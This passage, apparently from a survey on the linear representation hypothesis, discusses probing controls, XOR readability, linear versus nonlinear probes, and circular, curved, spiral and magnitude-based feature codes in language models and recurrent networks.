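*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random tags in the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best possible method is pure memorisation. Doing badly at memorisation doesn't make a probe better at measuring grammar. The paper also separates whether information is present from whether it is linearly readable, and argues for using a powerful probe to test whether it is present. A linear probe is better for testing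 what the next layer can read in one step, because a neuron in that layer has almost the same restriction.

Researchers now adapt controls to the shortcuts a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

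### Exclusive-ors nobody asked for

Control tasks detect a probe that memorises, but a probe can also read information that is in the activations and that the network has no apparent use for. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that if a language model stores two features linearly, a linear probe can often read their exclusive-or too, even if the model doesn't seem to need it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove this.

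Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and fitted probes to layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. Whether a statement begins with "Alice" has no obvious connection to whether it contains "not", but a linear probe could read the exclusive-or of the two almost perfectly on held-out statements. The same was true of the other pairs Marks tried, including whether a passage of random text ended in "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

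LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions and the training set had about 2,400 statements, so a linear probe could probably have fitted any labels on the training set. But its success on held-out statements means that the exclusive-or has a consistent effect on the activations.

In high dimensions, a probe can find an effect that is negligible in every single neuron. Suppose the exclusive-or shifts each of the 5,120 entries by 0.02, up when it is true and down when it is false, while everything else adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads one entry is wrong 48% of the time, almost as bad as guessing, but a probe that combines all the entries with the right signs is wrong about 0.2% of the time.

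An interaction between the two features in the activations is enough to produce small effects of this kind. A ReLU can create one, as the previous section showed, and one commenter on Marks's post pointed out that attention can too. If the same head helps to copy both features, the softmax gives each a smaller share when both are present.

Random layers may therefore be enough to make exclusive-ors readable, as Hänni and colleagues proved for very wide ones. Another commenter passed artificial data through ten random layers and could read the exclusive-ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature. But when Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, which kept their overall statistics but destroyed what the model had learned, probes could still read the single features but did no better on the exclusive-or than the 75% that a probe for "either one" gets automatically. Random weights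 alone therefore don't explain the original result, and the interactions probably come from computations that the model learned for other purposes.

Some of these exclusive-ors may be useful. Shah noted that a model might well combine "not" with other features, since "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Whether a sentence is true is the exclusive-or of whether the underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates it.

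The finding may not be general either. A commenter tried to replicate it in a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. The commenter could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%, which is no better than the automatic baseline. The commenter called this result tentative.

If unneeded exclusive-ors were as prominent as the features themselves, linear probes should often fail on new kinds of text. For example, if features a and b are each +1 or −1, their product is their exclusive-or, up to sign. Let the activation vector be (a, b, s·a·b), where s sets how prominent the exclusive-or is. If b is −1 throughout the training data, a probe for a will learn a direction like (1, 0, −s). On new data where b is +1, the probe's output is a(1 − s²). This is always zero when s = 1, which makes the probe useless, but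 when s = 0.5 it is 0.75a, which still has the right sign.

Probes often carry over to new text, which suggests that s is usually small. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third directions of greatest variance, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth direction onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" carried over less well to negated ones.

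These results show that probes alone give weaker support for the architectural argument. If probes can read features that the network doesn't use, their success in reading a feature it does use is not surprising. In Othello-GPT, however, probes could read ownership, which the network uses, far better than colour, which it apparently doesn't need.

### Linear against nonlinear probes

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a network stored a feature in a nonlinear code, a nonlinear probe should read it much better than a linear one. Several recent papers have compared the two kinds of probe, and most found little or no difference.

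*MedProb* (2026) trained probes to answer questions about medical images from the activations of two models that process images and text. A small nonlinear probe lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and raised it from 81.4% to 81.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether probes can detect that a model has read text containing hidden malicious instructions. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, the linear probes scored 0.948 to 0.972, depending on the layer, and the standard nonlinear probes scored 0.892 to 0.947.

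A nonlinear probe can closely approximate a linear one, so when it scores lower than the linear probe, it probably overfits or trains badly. A better nonlinear probe might still find extra information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Researchers also tend to report these comparisons in appendices, to justify using linear probes in the rest of the paper, so the comparisons may not be a fair sample.

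Nonlinear probes sometimes do better than linear ones. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), they improved accuracy overall, although the pattern across models and layers stayed the same. Lee and colleagues cite 2021 work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

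But a nonlinear probe may be doing the computation itself, so a gap between it and a linear probe doesn't prove that the network has a nonlinear code. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe scored up to 0.214 on the paper's measure of extracted information and a linear probe scored much lower, but the nonlinear probe's advantage was gone by layer 10. The same nonlinear probe scored 0.218 when it received only a list of the caption's words, so it was probably working out the relation from the words, as the Othello probe apparently worked out colour from ownership.

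### What unrestricted maps can prove

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the researcher may use any nonlinear map, a successful intervention doesn't settle whether the network computes a feature or the probe does. One might expect it to, since a probe that does its own computation shouldn't be able to control the network.

They study a common test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two words are equal. The test has four steps:

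- Run the network on two inputs and record the activation vectors of one layer.
- Apply a reversible map to both vectors that is supposed to put the variable into certain coordinates.
- Copy those coordinates from the second vector into the first, undo the map, and let the network finish.
- Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce with the variable changed in the same way.

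The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the activation space. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every network passes the test for every algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that the later layers can produce every possible answer.

If four inputs give four different activation vectors, those vectors identify the inputs, so a sufficiently flexible map can assign each vector whatever value of the variable the algorithm requires. When the researcher swaps a value and reverses the map, it can return an activation vector that happens to lead to the right answer. The researcher may then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

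This also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time. So did the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

Given this result, researchers who allow any map learn almost nothing from the test, but allowing only linear maps assumes what the linear representation hypothesis claims. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. One possible limit, suggested by the architecture, is to allow a map only as much computation as the next layer could do. This would exclude maps that decode information the next layer could not extract on its own, though it would not identify the right map.

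In the original Othello experiment, the gradient-based edits were evidence that the network used what the nonlinear probe had found, but they couldn't show that the network encoded it nonlinearly. The probe had only one hidden layer and performed poorly on a random network, so this evidence was much better than an unrestricted map would have provided. But the simpler linear edits showed that the nonlinearity came from the probe, not the network's code.

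Sutter and colleagues found that they could pass the test perfectly with simpler maps as training progressed. This fits the architectural argument well, since training seems to have put the relevant information into a more accessible form, at least on this task.

### Why the middle layers?

Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In several studies they discuss, probes and edits for sentiment work best there and then get worse in later layers. The accuracy of probes for time and place levels off about halfway through the network. In the viewpoint study, accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose until layer 20 of 28 and then declined. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detects true statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The nonlinear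 codes in Lee and colleagues' survey came most often from the last layer.

Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The theorems are about concepts that separate possible next words, such as "king" and "queen". They don't imply that the truth or sentiment of a whole passage should be clearest in the last layer. When a probe predicts the network's own output, as in Alain and Bengio's experiment, accuracy does rise all the way to the last layer. The way probes are scored may also contribute, since the ELMo layers swapped ranks when Hewitt and Liang accounted for memorisation.

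Linear accessibility could explain the rest, as an earlier section suggested, because a vector in the middle of the network has many later layers that can read it. The number of later layers is highest at the beginning, but many features take several layers to compute, so that number can't be the only factor. Probe accuracy should therefore rise as the network computes a feature and fall after the last layer that uses it.

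This is still a conjecture, and it must explain what causes the fall, because a vector stays in the residual stream until something removes it. Later layers could obscure it with other contributions or remove it, as the late-layer neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found may do. The Othello-GPT results only partly fit the conjecture. The nonlinear probe's error rose from 1.7% to 4.6% after the last layer, but linear probes for ownership were still 99.5% accurate at the last layer that Nanda and colleagues tested. With so few features in 512 dimensions, there may have been little need for the network to reuse the space.

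One could test the idea feature by feature. Editing a feature at successive layers would show where changing it stops affecting the output, and probes would show where it becomes harder to read. If accessibility explains the pattern, each feature should stay readable until changing it stops affecting the output, then become harder to read soon after.

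## Networks that use circles, curves and magnitudes

Researchers have found trained networks in which some features are not directions, although the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all or nearly all features are. Most of these features occupy several dimensions, and a neuron can still read something useful from them with one dot product and a threshold. They are therefore evidence against the idea that every feature lies on a single line, but they are consistent with the architectural argument. A code in small recurrent networks is a more serious exception, because no neuron can read most of it in one step.

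### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. Any two directions span a plane, so they first had to define when a plane holds one feature rather than two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they count as two features. A circle doesn't split in either way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

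To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a plane with many similar directions. They grouped an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Real data never fit the definition exactly, so they also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how irreducible they were, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

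They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 questions about days right and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation vector to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire vector. When they moved the point to other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

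A linear map fitted to seven days has enough freedom that it might find a circle where the model has none. But editing in the plane that the sparse autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well. After such an edit at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary method.

A circle works well for a network whose neurons take dot products. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a neuron has a bias of −0.7 and weights that point at Monday.

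| Day | Angle from Monday | Dot product | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 | 0 |

The neuron responds only to Monday, and rotating its weights could make it respond only to any other day instead. If the days lay on a straight line, numbered z = 1 to 7, one neuron could test only whether a day is before or after some point. Isolating Wednesday would take three neurons, combined as ReLU(z − 2) − 2 × ReLU(z − 3) + ReLU(z − 4), and only neurons in later layers could use the result.

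Picking out "Monday" on this circle requires the threshold, because the dot product is 0.62 for Tuesday. Under the strict definition in the first section it would have to be 0, so "Monday" is not linearly accessible in that sense.

A circle also makes it easy to move forward by a fixed number of days. Moving forward two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees, which is a linear map and takes Saturday to Monday. If the days were instead numbered along a line with Monday as 1, adding 2 to Saturday would give 8, which the network would still have to turn into 1.

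### What "linear" means for a circle

An early version of the work on circles prompted Olah to clarify what a linear representation is. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he calls his two conditions "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". The scaling condition restricts the shapes a feature can have. Scaling the vector for Tuesday up from zero traces a ray, and every point on that ray must mean Tuesday at a different intensity. Turning Tuesday into Wednesday requires changing the vector's angle.

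The circles seem to meet this condition. Engels and colleagues found that the largest principal component of each group was usually intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is more like a cone. They agree that the circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a researcher interested only in Tuesday can still probe for it or add its vector. Olah therefore thought most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. He thought researchers would have to start over if representations turned out not to be linear even in this broader sense.

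One could also describe the circle as seven separate directions that happen to lie in a plane. Olah suggested that continuity would favour treating the circle as a single feature, for example if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Mistral 7B does something similar, as its activations for "very late" on a given day lie towards the next day and those for "very early" lie towards the previous one.

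### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. Unlike the days of the week, line length doesn't repeat in a cycle, and it can take many more values. In text with a fixed line width, the model should predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters.

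When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Changing the count within these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model inserted a line break. A linear probe on an early layer still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the averages do not lie on a straight line. The researchers had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. A successful linear probe shows that the count itself is readable, but the network may depend on other functions of the count.

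The model needs to compare the character count with the line width. An attention head does this with a dot product between a query that depends on the count i and a key that depends on the width k. If both were on straight lines through zero, the score would be proportional to i × k. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 2,250, while a count of 60 on a 100-character line would score 6,000, although the first line has room for only 5 more characters and the second has room for 40.

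Suppose instead that count and width are angles, with 2 degrees for each character. The head can rotate one of them by 5 characters, which makes the score

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The 50-character line now scores 1 and the 100-character line scores 0.34, so the score is highest when 5 characters remain. Haiku's heads do roughly this with the real curves, rotating the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the width at a small offset. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

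A plain circle would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, since vectors 2 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9994. On an evenly spaced line, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A curve that twists through more dimensions can separate nearby counts better while keeping the vectors about equally long, but it gives some distant counts slightly similar vectors, which is a form of interference. Gurnee and colleagues got the same rippled shape from a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others.

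In the model's first layer, each of the main counting heads writes almost along a single line, and the sum of their outputs forms the curve. The right-angled path in the section on template matching arose in the same way, from two neurons that each wrote in a fixed direction.

Near the end of the network, Haiku determines whether the next word is longer than the remaining space. The two lengths lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on the 0.5-to-1 scale from the previous section. Gurnee and colleagues think the smaller range of lengths makes a strong curve unnecessary. Nearly straight lines are also enough because the final step only checks whether one number exceeds another, while the heads have to detect a match.

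T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* followed up this work in open models and also found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line.

### Why a single value might need a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that curves let later layers read more functions of a value. If later neurons use only z, a straight line or a gentle arc is enough. On the curve (z, z²) from the first section, a neuron can also read any quadratic function of z. With weights (4, −4), its weighted sum is 4z − 4z², which is 1 at z = 0.5 and 0 at both ends of the range from 0 to 1. Adding a bias of −0.9 makes the neuron active only when z is between about 0.34 and 0.66. No single neuron could pick out the middle of a straight line. If the curve also includes z³, a neuron can read cubic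 functions, and the same holds for higher powers.

On this view, networks curve their representations because the next layer starts with linear readings. Modell and colleagues call this a working hypothesis, and they didn't test whether later layers use the additional functions. Haiku is a good example of a network whose attention heads do use them.

Their experiments measure the shape of the curves. In GPT-2 small, the order of the twentieth-century years along their curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, then distances along the curve are proportional to distances between values. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these two distances had a correlation of 0.97.

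They also looked at Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles bend out of the plane. A two-dimensional plot can therefore hide structure that later layers might use.

### Numbers on a spiral

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number using a line and several circles. In their account, the vector for a number a is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and one circle together make a spiral. The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit.

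One neuron can read a last digit from this code. If its weights point at 3 on the ten-number circle, the dot product is 1 for 3, 13, 23 and so on, and at most 0.81 for numbers with any other last digit. A threshold of 0.9 then isolates the numbers that end in 3. One neuron could not do this if the numbers lay on a line. In GPT-J, the pre-activations of the neurons that matter most for addition rise and fall with these periods. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the pre-activations with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

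To test whether GPT-J uses the spiral, they gave it one addition problem, inserted a vector for a number from another problem, and measured how much this raised the score of the other problem's answer. The table shows the result at the best layer.

| Inserted vector | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Fitted line and circles | 7.21 |
| Fitted circles only | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
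| Fitted polynomial with nine powers of a | 3.09 |

The spiral worked worse than principal components for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably misses part of how the model represents numbers.

Addition is a difficult case for the argument that networks learn whichever representation is easiest to read. If numbers lay on a line, a weighted sum could add them without any neurons. Adding angles requires products, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish how GPT-J computes them.

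They suspect that GPT-J uses the spiral because it improves accuracy. On a line from 0 to 198, distinguishing 57 from 58 requires an error below 0.5, or about 0.25% of the range. On the circle with T = 10, the last digit is still right if the angle is off by almost 18 degrees, or 5% of a full turn. Once the last digit is known, the circle with T = 100 can supply the tens digit with the same tolerance. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added numbers using only the line, which is noisy. A network may therefore use a representation that is harder to compute with because it tolerates larger errors.

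### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that cannot be read in one step. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores the information required for later steps in a single state vector. The researchers trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. As a network repeated a sequence, each token it produced became its next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 entries in the state vector repeated between 95% and 100% of sequences perfectly.

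To find out how the networks stored the tokens, Csordás and colleagues edited the state vector and checked whether the network then produced the edited sequence. They tried three kinds of edit, each based on a different hypothesis. The first was that the network has a separate subspace for each position. The second was that it has one for each pair of neighbouring positions. The third was that it stores a given token along the same direction at every position and marks the position by the vector's length. The table gives the success rate for each kind of edit.

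| Entries in state vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Position as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The largest networks keep each position in its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest, but the two smallest evidently don't. In the smallest networks, only the edit based on length works. That edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses.

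Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one token at a time. They illustrate it with a simplified model in which each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as the one before. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A is then stored as

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The network decodes it in three steps:

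- The first entry is larger, so the network outputs A. It receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.16, 0.4).
- The second entry is now larger, so it outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4), which leaves (0.16, 0).
- The first entry is larger again, so it outputs A.

This works for longer sequences too, because the remaining tokens together are never more than two thirds as long as the current one.

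Only the first token is readable immediately. With two symbols and three positions, there are eight possible sequences. The best single neuron identifies the first token in all eight, the second in six and the third in five. Guessing would get four.

Similarly, on the trained networks with 64 entries, a linear probe had an accuracy of 1% and a probe with a hidden layer 4%, so one additional layer of computation is not enough. A recurrent probe reached 98% when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% without them.

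The simplified code fits the formula h = Az if "A in first position" and "A in third position" count as separate features. Their representation vectors are then (1, 0) and (0.16, 0), and every stored sequence is a sum of such vectors. The layer h = z₁ + 2z₂ in the first section was also linear in this sense without being linearly accessible. However, the onion code violates Olah's scaling condition, because shortening the vector for "A in first position" eventually turns it into the vector for "A in third position" rather than a weaker version of the same feature.

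The onion code appeared only when the state vector was small and the network could remove each token after producing it. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. With a state vector of 64 entries, these networks still solved the task, but a linear probe now had an accuracy of 89%, and edits to the subspaces for pairs succeeded 95% of the time.

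This comparison supports a broader version of the architectural argument, because changing how the network could read its state changed the code it learned, even though the task and network size stayed the same. Even with the onion code, the output layer linearly reads the remaining token with the largest magnitude at every step. The network can use a code that takes nine steps to decode because it needs only one token per step. These conditions are close to those described earlier as likely to favor a nonlinear code.

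Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise in large language models, whose residual streams are small compared with the number of features they have to store. However, the onion code gives access to tokens only in a fixed order, while a transformer can use attention to look up any earlier token at that token's position. A transformer therefore gains less from packing a whole sequence into one vector, and peeling off nine tokens in a single pass would probably take many layers.

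### Can any code be called linear?

A defender of the strong hypothesis could answer most of these examples by choosing different features. The spiral is linear by construction if the features are the number and its sines and cosines, and the circle of days is linear if the features are two coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues could reconstruct Haiku's curve closely from ten sparse features, each active over its own range of character counts, so a defender could say that the model has ten directions rather than a curve. But if defenders can choose new features after every failure, no experiment can refute the hypothesis.

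Lee and colleagues reply that anyone making a claim must name its model, layer, feature and dataset in advance, as the first section said. The flat circle formed by the seven days of the week shows why the choice of feature matters so much.

| Feature | Can one neuron or dot product read it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the day is Monday | Yes, with a threshold |
| Whether it is a weekend | Yes, with a threshold |
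| The day's number, from 1 to 7 | Poorly: the best linear reading explains 66% of the variance |
| Whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday | No threshold works |

These answers don't depend on whether we call the circle's coordinates the "real" features. Likewise, a linear method can find the third token in a recurrent network with 1,024 entries but not in one with 64, whatever we call the smaller network's features.

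The reply makes the hypothesis testable but much narrower. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about one feature doesn't justify a claim about another, and that results for one model may not hold for others. The architectural argument helps identify which features to test, namely those that later layers use directly, such as ownership in Othello.

Researchers often have no such guide. Modell and colleagues first assumed that the distance between two years is the number of years between them, but distances along GPT-2's curve did not fit this assumption. They then measured distance by log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. Distances on the new scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The scale is plausible, but they chose it after the first one failed. A fair test would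 apply the same logarithmic formula to another model, with that model's release year in place of 2019.
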